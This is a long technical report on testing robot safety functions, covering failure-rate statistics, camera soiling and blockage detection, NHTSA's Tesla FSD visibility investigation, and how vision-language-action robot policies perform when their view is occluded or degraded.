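The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In their survey of learning robots, Gao and colleagues calculate that 20 trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate, and 50 trials leave 5.8%. Fifty trials is a respectable number in robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, cites a team that runs 50 rollouts on real hardware for each combination of task, policy and condition. Even if all 50 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 17.

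To show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the robot must complete n trials without a failure, where 0.99ⁿ is less than 0.05. The smallest such n is 299. If the manufacturer wants to allow one failure, the test needs 473 trials. The probability of no more than one failure at a true rate of 1% is then 0.99⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷², which is just under 5%.

The longer test is less likely to reject a good robot. A robot that fails once in a thousand approaches has a 74% chance of passing the 299-trial test and a 92% chance of passing the 473-trial test. The manufacturer has to choose between them in advance. If it plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 473, the probability that a robot with a true failure rate of 1% passes rises to about 7.6%.

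*Sequential tests* let testers check results before all the trials are done, because the calculation accounts for the repeated checks. Gao and colleagues describe one that compares two policies in 10 to 50 trials and saves up to 32% of them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to measurements more detailed than pass or fail. For the warehouse robot, that could be the stopping distance in centimetres.

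The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact bound on the failure rate for any number of failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a procedure for certifying learned policies, uses it because common approximations are unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero, as it should be for a safety function.

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent. If a tester drives the robot 299 times past the same mannequin, in the same aisle, with the same film on the window, the runs may amount to little more than one trial. Suppose the 299 trials cover only 30 different arrangements, and repeats of an arrangement always give the same result. The tester then has 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same reasoning to claims about unfamiliar objects, counting objects rather than rollouts. For the warehouse robot, the number of independent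 trials depends on how many different dirt patterns, mannequins, outfits and places the tester uses.

The trials also have to be a random sample of the real operating conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) states this assumption explicitly and draws each test environment independently from the range of environments the robot will meet. If low sun shines into the aisle during 5% of real approaches but none of the test approaches, 299 passes are no evidence of how the robot performs in low sun.

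Since there is no list of all future approaches to sample from, the manufacturer can instead log light levels, dirt, clothing and positions at several warehouses and draw test conditions from the log. An inspector should then ask which seasons, shifts and sites the log leaves out.

The number of trials grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls. Showing a rate below 0.01% takes 29,956 trials without a failure, a strong reason to do some of the testing in simulation. Statistical methods can combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one such method saves up to a quarter of the real trials when real and simulated results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

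### Running the same approach twice

To tell whether the dirt caused the failures, the tester has to compare results with and without it. Differences between the starting positions can obscure the effect. Gao and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

*Paired trials* remove much of this noise. The robot does the same task from the same starting state twice, once with the perturbation and once without. In a warehouse, the tester can mark the robot's starting point on the floor and put the mannequin back in the same place. In simulation, the tester can restore the starting state exactly. Wang, Liu and colleagues also gave both runs of a pair the same random seed, because their policy is partly random and can choose different actions for identical images.

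*McNemar's test* uses only the pairs in which the result changed. If the perturbation had no effect, a change from pass to fail would be as likely as a change from fail to pass. When Wang, Liu and colleagues turned the camera by up to 6 degrees, the result changed in 27 of 80 pairs, 21 from pass to fail and 6 from fail to pass. If both changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. When they shifted the robot's base by about 2 cm and 2 degrees, 14 pairs changed from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time, so the effect of the shift is uncertain.

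The comparison works only if testers also repeat the trials that failed. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repeated 1,434 simulated scenes that various VLAs had passed, this time under different lighting, and the models passed 61.3% of them again. The lighting probably caused most of that drop, but the design could detect only losses because it didn't repeat the scenes that had failed. Under the mildest camera turn in *RoboCasa-Shift*, four pairs went from pass to fail and four from fail to pass, so the success rate stayed the same. If the testers had repeated only the 59 original passes, they would have reported a 7% loss.

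A very small trial almost always gives an inconclusive McNemar test, so an inconclusive result does not show that a perturbation is harmless. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), a study of how little the robots in a team need to communicate, instead passes a lower-communication policy only if the paired results show, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is at most five percentage points below that of a reference policy.

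The same method gives a different result from McNemar's test for the mildest camera turn. The observed difference is zero, but with only 80 pairs the true success rate could be almost 11 points lower, so the policy would fail the five-point mark. This kind of test suits a safety claim because running too few trials doesn't help a manufacturer pass.

### When several things go wrong together

A real approach may combine a dirty window, dim light and a worker in a dark coat. Suppose the manufacturer wants to test six factors: dirt, light level, light direction, clothing, the robot's speed, and how much of the person a pallet hides. Three settings for each factor give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. At 299 trials per combination and one minute per trial, the test would run day and night for 151 days.

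A *pairwise design* is a small set of combinations in which every setting of each factor occurs at least once with every setting of every other factor. Six factors with three settings each form 15 pairs of factors, and each of these has nine pairs of settings, which makes 135. Each combination covers 15 pairs of settings, so a design needs at least nine combinations. In practice it takes 12, because some pairs are covered more than once. Testing 12 combinations with 299 trials each takes about 60 hours.

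The 12 runs can miss failures that occur only when three settings combine, because they cover at most 240 of the 540 possible three-setting combinations. If the robot fails only when heavy dirt, dim light and a dark coat occur together, the runs may never include that case. Engineers can add runs for combinations they have reason to suspect. This one is an obvious choice because each setting makes the person harder to distinguish from the background.

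Sawada and Kasahara provide evidence that combined perturbations can cause failures that separate tests miss. They ran six vision-language-action models in simulation on 400 combinations of task and starting state, first with each of six perturbations alone and then with all six together. At the mildest perturbation level, one model failed 13% of the combined trials, and three-quarters of those failures were in cases where it had passed all six separate tests. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the model's actions are partly random.

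Randomness in the policy is less likely to explain the results for OpenVLA-OFT, which Sawada and Kasahara do not list among the models with random outputs. At the middle level, 13.5% of cases passed every separate test but failed the combined one, while 13.75% failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. These two groups almost cancelled out in the overall success rate. The experiment does not show which pairs or triples of perturbations were responsible, and Sawada and Kasahara write that finding out would take targeted tests of combinations.

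Another approach is to look for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for testing robot arms, samples combinations of physical quantities such as an object's mass, size and friction. It sorts them into safe, boundary and danger zones, then concentrates further trials near the boundary. This efficiently finds the limits of the operating conditions, but the resulting failure rate should not go into the 3/n formula because the sample deliberately contains a higher proportion of difficult cases than the robot would meet at work.

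### Average, worst case or threshold?

The tester also has to decide how to combine results from different conditions into one verdict. Suppose detector A finds at least 99.5% of people when dirt covers up to 20% of the window, but only 85% when it covers 40%. Detector B finds 98% at every level. Detector B has the better average and the better worst-case result. But if the robot stops automatically whenever dirt covers more than 20% of the window, A misses at most 0.5% of people while the robot is moving, and B misses 2%.

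An average-case pass mark weights each condition, ideally by how often it occurs. It suits measures such as deliveries per day, where good days can make up for bad ones. For a safety function, it lets excellent results with a clean window offset failures to detect people through a dirty one.

A worst-case pass mark allows no failures on any input in a stated set. Random trials cannot show that a system meets it, because they may miss an input that causes a failure. Formal proofs can, but usually only for small sets. AESIA's guideline gives the example of one picture of a car and its rotations by 5 degrees.

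A threshold mark sets a minimum result for each condition within a stated range. The warehouse robot has a threshold mark because it must pass at every level of dirt, and a good result at one level cannot make up for a poor one at another. This type of mark suits a safety claim best because it specifies the conditions, the permitted failure rate and the confidence, so an inspector can compare each with the site.

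Requiring a pass at every level also limits the risk of approving an unsafe robot. A robot that fails in 1% or more of approaches at any level has at most a 5% chance of passing that level, and so at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test. This limit no longer holds if the manufacturer tests many versions of the software and sells whichever one passes. If 20 versions each fail in 1% of approaches at one level, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 299 trials at that level without a failure. The manufacturer should either settle on one version before the test or require stronger evidence for each version, as the robot-team study did by tightening its confidence bounds to account for the number of policies it compared.

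## How is a blocked or blinded camera tested, and can the robot notice it?

The warehouse robot must detect dirt on its camera before it can give the stop command that the Machinery Regulation requires. Before testing the policy, the manufacturer therefore has to test the camera, to measure how much of the view a given blockage removes, and the blockage detector, to measure how reliably and how soon it raises an alarm.

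### Dirtying a lens on purpose

Engineers call dirt on a camera *soiling*, and most of what they know about it comes from cars. *SoildNet* (2019), an early soiling detector, has examples of grass, fog, raindrops, dirt and mud splashes. The thesis *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) adds detergent foam. It also separates static soiling, such as mud that dries in place, from dynamic soiling, mostly water and foam, which moves across the image. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes how condensation can form between the lens and its outer cover in Tesla cars, where no wiper can reach it.

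| Cause | How testers reproduce it | What the method gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mud, dust, grass | Smear it on the window by hand | No two smears are alike |
| Water drops | Drip or spray water on the window | Slow drips lack the force of rain at speed |
| Frost, condensation | Chill the camera, then expose it to damp air | The pattern changes while the test runs |
| Scratches, cracks | Damage spare windows | Each window is a single sample |
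| Glare | Aim a strong lamp from a measured angle | Few lamps match the sun's brightness |
| Fog, airborne dust | Fill a chamber, or compute it from distances | A chamber is too short for distant people |
| Tape or another cover | Stick it on the window | Little, if its size and place match real cases |
| Lost or frozen frames | Drop, delay or repeat frames in software | The fault may enter after the check it should test |

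Real dirt on the camera window affects the image realistically, but it is hard to apply the same way twice. Films printed with a dirt pattern are easier to repeat because testers can put the same film on and take it off between paired trials. The film itself also reflects some light and slightly softens the picture, so the comparison run needs a clean film over the window.

Water on the lens is harder to reproduce. Porav and colleagues built a rig that dripped water on one lens and kept a second lens beside it clean, giving two views of nearly the same scene. Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019), in *SoilingNet*, object that slow dripping does not capture how hard rain splashes against a moving car's lens. The surface of the camera's window also affects the test. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) lists hydrophilic and hydrophobic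 surfaces among the ways to keep cameras clear of rain. Water spreads into a film on the first and gathers into beads on the second, so results from spraying an uncoated window may not apply to a camera sold with a coated one.

*Fault injection* means introducing a fault deliberately, which is easy to do and to repeat exactly with a video stream. A small program between camera and detector can drop every tenth frame, repeat the last frame for two seconds, or replay an old recording. The program's position matters because if the robot checks for frozen frames as they arrive from the cable, freezing them after that point doesn't test the check. A fault in the sensor also differs from one in the software that copies images to memory, so a thorough test injects the same freeze at several points.

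### What a patch hides

The simplest blockage to calculate is a sharp, opaque patch on the image. For a lens with a viewing angle θ, a patch that covers a share s of the image width hides a strip of the scene at distance d whose width is

w = 2·d·tan(θ/2)·s

With a 90-degree lens, tan(θ/2) is 1, so a patch over the central 10% of the image width hides a strip 0.2·d wide at distance d. A person 0.5 m wide disappears behind it beyond 2.5 m. That distance is 5 m for a 5% patch and 1.25 m for a 20% patch.

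By the previous section's stopping calculation, the warehouse robot has to detect a person at 2.1 m to stop with half a metre to spare. With the 10% patch, a person straight ahead begins to show on either side of the patch at 2.5 m. At 2.1 m about 4 cm is visible on each side, and a detector is unlikely to recognise a person from so little. The 20% patch hides the person completely until 1.25 m. The robot needs 1.58 m to stop, so it hits them at about 0.8 m/s.

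A person's height makes them a little harder to hide completely. A round patch with a diameter of 10% of the image width completely hides a 1.7 m tall person only if they are more than 8.5 m away. Any closer, their head or feet remain visible. Whether a detector can find someone from their feet depends on its training images.

Motion often doesn't bring a person hidden behind the patch into view. If the robot and the person are each moving in a straight line at a constant speed and are on course to collide, the person stays at the same angle from the robot, so the patch keeps hiding them.

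### Why real dirt looks different

Real dirt sits on or just in front of the lens, far too close to be in focus. The light that forms one pixel enters through the whole opening of the lens, called the aperture. Light from a distant point arrives as a parallel beam as wide as the aperture, and a speck of dirt blocks only the part of the beam that hits it.

Suppose the aperture is D = 2 mm across and the window is z = 10 mm in front of it. A speck of diameter p smaller than D can block at most (p/D)² of the beam, so a 1 mm speck dims what is behind it by at most a quarter and doesn't hide it. The dimming covers a range of directions (p + D)/z wide, or 15% of the image width for a 90-degree lens, and fades gradually towards the edges of that range.

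If the blob is wider than the aperture, its image has a fully dark core (p − D)/z wide. It takes a blob of mud 4 mm across to black out the central 10% of the picture's width, and that blob also dims the rest of the central 30%. The sharp patch in the earlier calculation therefore corresponds to a fairly large lump of mud, and the calculation ignores the soft border around the dark core.

This affects the warehouse robot's test, which puts opaque specks on a clear film until they cover up to 40% of the window. Suppose the camera uses a 22 by 17 mm area of the window. Fine dust over 20% of that area blocks about 20% of the light in every beam, and the camera can largely compensate with a longer exposure. The same area of dirt in one central blob, about 10 mm across, blacks out nearly 40% of the image width. A manufacturer who chose fine specks would test little more than how the robot handles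 a slightly darker image, so the specification has to give the size of the specks as well as their total area.

Dirt on the camera dims the image, blurs it and lowers its contrast. Water drops act as small, badly shaped lenses and blur whatever is behind them. Dust and dried smears scatter light from lamps or the sun across the picture as a pale haze. A film of dust that is harmless under even lighting can therefore blind the camera when it faces a low sun.

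Synthetic overlays, which add dirt to a clean image by software, vary in how much of this they reproduce. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) tests programs that build a map from camera images while tracking the camera's position. It draws each particle as a dark spot with a soft edge, and where spots overlap it keeps the more opaque value so that the overlap doesn't become unrealistically black. Its four severity levels have 15, 40, 80 and 150 particles. The soft edges are a clear improvement on sharp patches, but particle size is set in pixels, so a tester still has to calculate the right setting for a particular robot from the aperture and the window distance.

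*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds dirt, water blur, scratches and recorded soiling patterns to a public set of driving images. For dirt, it divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid, places patches at random within each cell, and makes them stronger where the background is bright. It offers three levels from light to heavy. Because the patches are spread over the whole grid, this method is better at imitating road dust than at imitating a single large blob that hides a person.

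A third approach trains a network to add dirt to clean images. Uřičář and colleagues used CycleGAN, which learns from separate sets of clean and soiled images without needing matching pairs. The generated images looked convincing, but the method gave practically no control over the type or location of the dirt. It is therefore useful for training a detector but poorly suited to a graded test. In their comparison of training methods on whole images, adding the generated images raised the share of soiling detected from 55% to 58%, while false alarms stayed at 14%.

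### Checks that need no training

A robot can check for a frozen camera feed by comparing each frame with the previous one. If every pixel matches, the feed has probably frozen, because random sensor noise almost always changes some pixel values even when nothing in view moves. Heavy compression can remove this noise, however, so a robot parked in front of a still scene may raise a false alarm. A counter that the sensor writes into each frame is more dependable, but a counter added at a later stage can keep advancing while the image stays the same.

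The detector next measures contrast by dividing the image into tiles and calculating the standard deviation of each tile's brightness divided by its mean. For example, a clear tile with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30 has a ratio of 0.30. Haze that replaces half the scene's light with an even glow of 200 raises the mean to 150 and halves the standard deviation to 15, so the ratio falls to 0.10. An alarm threshold between these values would detect the haze. It would miss opaque dust that removes 20% of the light, because the dust lowers the mean and standard deviation by the same proportion and leaves the ratio at 0.30. A blank white wall can also cause a false alarm, because it has low contrast even through a clean lens.

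Movement can help a robot distinguish dirt on the lens from a wall in front of it, because a static smear stays on the same pixels. If one region of the image hardly changes over several seconds of driving while the regions around it change, the cause is probably on the lens. This check cannot work at start-up, before the robot has moved, and it is less reliable when water is running down the lens.

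### Teaching a network to find dirt

Because such rules are limited, the French car-parts supplier Valeo trained neural networks for the task. For SoilingNet, Uřičář and colleagues collected 76,448 images from four fisheye cameras around a car, taking every tenth frame from short recordings. People drew rough outlines around the soiling and labelled it opaque or transparent. The network classified each 64 × 64 pixel tile of an image.

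The detector found about 99% of soiled tiles on every camera, but only 59% of the tiles it flagged on the front camera were soiled, and 71% on the best camera. False alarms wasted water from the tank because the detector triggered a water jet. Fast driving caused some of them, since motion blur looks like a transparent film on the lens.

*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) estimates the *coverage* of each class in a tile, meaning the share of the tile's pixels that belong to that class. The paper gives the example of a tile that is 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent. A classifier that outputs only the largest class would call this tile clean, though dirt covers more than half of it. The network's typical error was about ten percentage points per class.

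They also tested ordinary classification on about 187,000 tiles and published the full table of right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy works out at 87%, but that figure is a poor measure of safety. About half of the errors confused one grade of dirt with another, and nearly all the rest were false alarms, which occurred on 9% of clean tiles. The classifier made the dangerous error, calling a soiled tile clean, on 0.8% of soiled tiles. For opaque dirt, that rate ranged from 0.06% on the right-hand camera to 1.5% on the rear camera. The classifier often mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt.

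Valeo released 5,000 of its soiling images as part of WoodScape, a public driving dataset, and they became the standard images for later work. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) reports serious faults in them. The images come in runs of seven or eight frames from the same scene, and the official split puts frames from one run into both the training and the test set, so a network can score well by recognising the scene. The paper also identifies 685 images with cut-off labels, 519 with ambiguous labels and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. Valeo's own studies balanced their test sets by type of soiling but don't mention keeping each recording within a single set, so their figures may also be too favourable because a network could recognise the scenes.

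Beránek and colleagues split the data again, keeping each run together, and trained networks that label every pixel instead of every tile. The best network reached 94.0% accuracy, against 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable because Valeo used its full private dataset. They also describe TiledSoilingNet's tiles as 4 × 4 pixels, but Das and colleagues seem to have meant 4 × 4 tiles per image, which would make the figures even less comparable.

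The 497 test images come from only about 65 scenes, so they are weaker evidence than 497 independent trials would be, for the reasons given in the previous section. The test labels also still contain their original mistakes. For a robot maker, the more useful result may be that training on images with the errors and ambiguous labels removed gave about the same accuracy as training on everything, in less time. A warehouse operator who wants a detector for its own kind of dust might therefore need only a few thousand carefully labelled images.

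### When two sensors disagree

A detector that uses only the suspect image has to infer a blockage from how the image looks. A second source of information allows a more direct test, and the simplest one is wheel speed. If the measured wheel speed is 1.5 m/s and nothing in the image moves, the feed has frozen, even if its frame counter is still running. The same comparison can reveal a loop of old frames when the robot turns and the images don't show the turn.

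If two cameras have overlapping views, software can compare the area they share. Mud on one lens darkens or blurs part of that camera's image but not the other's. Software can also compare the camera network's output with measurements from a laser scanner or radar. If the scanner measures an obstacle two metres ahead and the camera network outputs "clear floor", at least one of them is wrong.

When a camera and another sensor disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong, since a laser may pass through a glass door that the camera shows clearly. Comparing sensors also doesn't help when both fail together, as when two cameras face the same low sun. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) notes that earlier work, including SoilingNet and TiledSoilingNet, focused on the camera views and left open how soiling affects systems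 that merge several sensors into one overhead map.

### Misses, false alarms and time to alert

The *miss rate* is the share of blockages for which the detector raises no alarm within a set time. Testers should report it by blockage size and position, for example for four sizes of blob at nine places on the window, because an average can hide misses in the centre. A sharp patch covering 12% of the image width hides a whole person at 2.1 m, so the detector has to detect much smaller patches, at least at the heights where people appear.

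False alarms should be counted per hour of operation. At ten frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean frames would produce about 36 false alarms an hour if the errors were independent. Requiring five flagged frames in a row removes most of these, but it delays detection by at least 0.4 seconds, during which the robot travels 60 cm. It also does little to prevent false alarms with a persistent cause, such as the clouds that caused errors in TiledSoilingNet.

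*Time to alert* is the time between the blockage passing the permitted limit and the alarm going out. If mud splashes the window when a person is 5 m away, the alarm has to come before the robot reaches the 2.1 m mark, which takes just under two seconds. Testers should report the slowest cases, because the average can look good even when a few alarms arrive too late. Blockages that never cause an alarm have no time to alert, and leaving them out of the average makes a detector look faster than it is.

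### Tesla and the late alert

The best-documented dispute over such a detector concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the human driver remains responsible. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency asked broadly whether FSD works properly when visibility is poor. The question has since narrowed to whether the system detects when its cameras are performing worse and warns the driver in time.

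Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect degraded vision as part of the change. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the agency's preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 105 km/h a car covers 29 metres in a second, so an alert just before impact can come too late for the driver to respond, yet a yes-or-no score would still count it as a detection.

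On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for review. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and the update would probably not have changed the other six.

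Nobody can calculate a miss rate from nine crashes without knowing how often FSD encountered glare, fog or dust, and how often it gave a timely alert. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for much of the missing information in 24 numbered requests. Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, and how long it then takes to issue the alert. It also has to supply true and false positives and negatives for two versions of its detector, and list the conditions the system cannot recognise. NHTSA also asks about updates meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real cases. Another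 request is for the reasons behind a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The alert's design matters because a driver may not notice it even when the detector works perfectly.

Tesla says publicly that cameras are enough. According to NHTSA, the company said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance in glare. *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), published by Electrek, an outlet openly critical of Tesla, quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as arguing that adding radar "actually reduces signal/noise". He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone but said no such radar existed, a claim Electrek disputes.

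Musk's argument has some merit for driving, because false radar returns can cause needless braking. It is weaker for detecting a blinded camera, because a second sensor can help with that without being better than the camera, as long as it keeps working in glare or dust. NHTSA has asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", but the document's contents are not public, and its title alone isn't evidence for or against radar.

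Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about that document. The requests for alert times and detector error counts kept the August deadline. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis that had not led to a recall.

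Tesla has continued to change the software. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (November 2026), the new version has "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and smoother speed control in bad weather. The 25x figure is Tesla's own and covers safety-critical cases in general, so it doesn't measure how well the cars detect glare or fog.

NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, and it may also close the case without seeking one, so an open investigation is not a finding of defect (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). According to Electrek, this stage usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

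## How much do robots lose when their view is blocked or conditions change?

In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed the surroundings of simulated robot arms in 14 ways and found that the success rates of five leading models fell by 30 to 50%. In VLATest, Wang and colleagues automatically generated 18,604 simulated scenes to test seven vision-language-action models (VLAs) and concluded that the models were not robust enough for practical use.

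Most later tests build on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a single arm does 40 household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The arm usually has two cameras, a fixed one that shows the whole scene and one on its wrist. Good policies now complete well over 90% of these tasks, which makes them hard to tell apart. The newer benchmarks therefore keep LIBERO's tasks but change the conditions, and all of them run complete rollouts.

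### Seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change, one at a time. They moved the fixed camera, started the arm in a different posture, changed the lighting, gave the table and walls new textures, added blur or fog to the images, moved or added objects, and reworded the instruction.

On average, the models completed 91% of the unchanged tasks, but only 28% after the camera moved and 31% when the arm started in a new posture. They completed 51% with degraded images, 61% with new lighting, 61% with moved or added objects, 65% with reworded instructions and 68% with new textures.

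According to the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus*, the camera could move to twice its normal distance, shift around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turn by 2 to 10 degrees. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, which fits a 2-degree turn, but the widest shifts were large.

The models behind these averages also differ widely. New lighting cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an early open VLA, from 77% to 4%, while its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, dropped only from 97% to 86%. One reason is that OpenVLA uses only the fixed camera, while OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded 68% of the time under new lighting, rather than 86%, and 17% of the time after the fixed camera moved, rather than 60%. LIBERO-Plus moves only the fixed camera, so the wrist view stays much as it was in training.

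Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames to see how much the wrist view contributes. Success fell to almost zero when both cameras were black, but three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks when only the fixed camera was black. When the arm started in a new posture, however, OpenVLA-OFT did slightly better without the wrist camera (44% against 37%), perhaps because a new posture changes the wrist view too.

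### Covering part of the picture

In *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven policies succeeded in 79–97% of clean episodes but only 40–63% of perturbed ones. Each policy ran 200 clean episodes and 13,200 perturbed ones, which covered 22 perturbations at three levels of severity. Ten of the perturbations affect the images, including one that covers part of the lens. The rest affect the instruction, the arm's readings of its own position, the execution of its actions or the surrounding scene. LIBERO-Plus blurs and fogs images but has no graded test with part of the lens covered.

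Occlusion was the most damaging of the 22 tested. A randomly shaped polygon covered 10, 20 or 40% of the image, much as a sticker or mud would. Relative robustness averaged 32.7% and ranged from 23% to 44% across models. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 62% of episodes with 10% of the image covered, 45% with 20% covered and 21.5% with 40% covered. The weakest, UniVLA, succeeded in 28%, 18% and 8% of episodes at the same coverage levels.

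The type of occlusion mattered as well as its area. π0.5 had a 53.5% success rate when splashes of water, milk, coffee or juice covered 36% of the image, more than twice its rate when a polygon covered 40%. The small difference in area is unlikely to explain this gap. Splashes may leave useful parts of the scene visible between the drops or through the liquid.

The size of these losses is somewhat uncertain, because π0.5's success rate also fell from 97% to 74% under the mildest image noise, which a person would barely notice. Noise five times stronger lowered it only to 70%. With five extra objects on the table, a much more visible change, π0.5 succeeded in 93% of episodes. The mildest noise also caused sudden drops of 22 points for UniVLA and 30 for TBD-VLA. Chen and colleagues don't explain these drops. A large loss that hardly grows as the noise increases suggests that something besides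 the noise differed between the clean and perturbed runs.

Comparing occlusion with mild noise, instead of with the clean runs, removes much of this unexplained loss. Measured this way, π0.5 keeps 84% of its success with a tenth of the image covered, 61% with a fifth covered and 29% with two-fifths covered. Occlusion is still a serious problem, but the 32.7% figure probably overstates its effect.

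### Hiding the bowl or hiding the gripper

Covering objects reduced success much less in some of the tests in *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that ran six policies through about 196,000 simulated episodes. Three of the policies were VLAs and three were *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. In one set of tests, a mask covered between a quarter and all of the object the arm had to pick up, and success fell only from 93–99% to 81–93%.

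The two benchmarks block different parts of the view, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The object mask in *LIBERO-VPro* leaves the gripper, the destination and the rest of the table visible, and in some versions it covers the object for only part of the run. The polygon in LIBERO-MOR can fall anywhere in the image, so it can hide the gripper, object and destination at once.

LIBERO-VPro also masks the gripper and the areas where it touches the object or the object touches its destination. These masks produce losses closer to those in LIBERO-MOR. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 91% of episodes with the target object masked, 16% with the gripper and contact areas masked, and 22% with the LIBERO-MOR polygon. For π0.5, the figures were 93%, 48% and 43%. Masking the gripper itself reduced success the most for all six models.

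A likely reason is that some policies locate the gripper by sight. In *LIBERO-RIG*, a benchmark of hardware changes, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) completely corrupted the gripper position reported to OpenVLA-OFT. The policy still completed 97% of one group of tasks, its normal rate. If it depends so little on the reported position, it can't use that position instead when a mask hides the gripper.

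The LIBERO-MOR results suggest the opposite. Noise of about 5 cm in the reported hand position cut OpenVLA-OFT's success there to 11.5%. A control test by Cui and colleagues might explain the difference. When they fed 2 cm of noise to the controller that moves the arm, instead of to the policy, success fell from 96% to 47% because the arm moved to the wrong places. If the noise in LIBERO-MOR also reached the controller, the results would be consistent. However, Chen and colleagues describe the noise as a change to the policy's input, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

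### Missing and outdated views

Losing a whole camera view was far worse than losing sight of one object. In LIBERO-VPro, the models' success rates fell to between 10% and 29% when one of the two views disappeared or was replaced by a constant image or a copy of the other view. Five of the six models did better with only the wrist camera (20–49%) than with only the fixed one (1–15%). The sixth, LaWAM, succeeded 35% of the time with only the fixed camera and 1% with only the wrist camera.

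Policies trained on two camera views can become dependent on both, in which case the second camera is not a backup but another part whose failure stops the task. A manufacturer that counts on it as the "technical redundancy" mentioned in the AI Act would have to train and test the policy with either view missing.

Outdated images were about as harmful as missing ones. LIBERO-VPro delayed one camera's images, froze them or replayed older ones, while the other camera stayed current. Success fell to 17–35%. Late actions cause a similar problem. In LIBERO-MOR, a delay of five steps (a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual 20 steps a second) between the policy's output and the arm's movement reduced relative robustness to 16–44%.

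The models coped better with short interruptions, with success rates of 68–86% under brief blackouts or bursts of noise. The effect depended on when the interruption happened. Losing the image while the gripper closed on the object did little harm, but losing it while the arm reached for the object or carried it often did more. Tests that always blank the camera at the same point in a task could therefore give misleadingly good or bad results.

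LIBERO-VPro includes 200 rollouts on a real arm, with two policies, two tasks and ten trials in each condition. When the fixed camera's image was blacked out, π0.5 fell from ten successes in ten to none on a pick-and-place task, and from ten to one on a simpler box-moving task. When that camera's image was delayed by one planning cycle, π0.5 succeeded twice on the first task and all ten times on the second. No successes in ten trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, by the formula from the section on pass marks. But the falls from ten successes to none or one are too large to attribute to chance.

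### When success comes from memory

A robot arm can pick up a bowl it cannot see if the bowl is in the same place as in training. High success with a hidden target may therefore show that the policy has memorised positions, and reveal little about how well it copes with occlusion.

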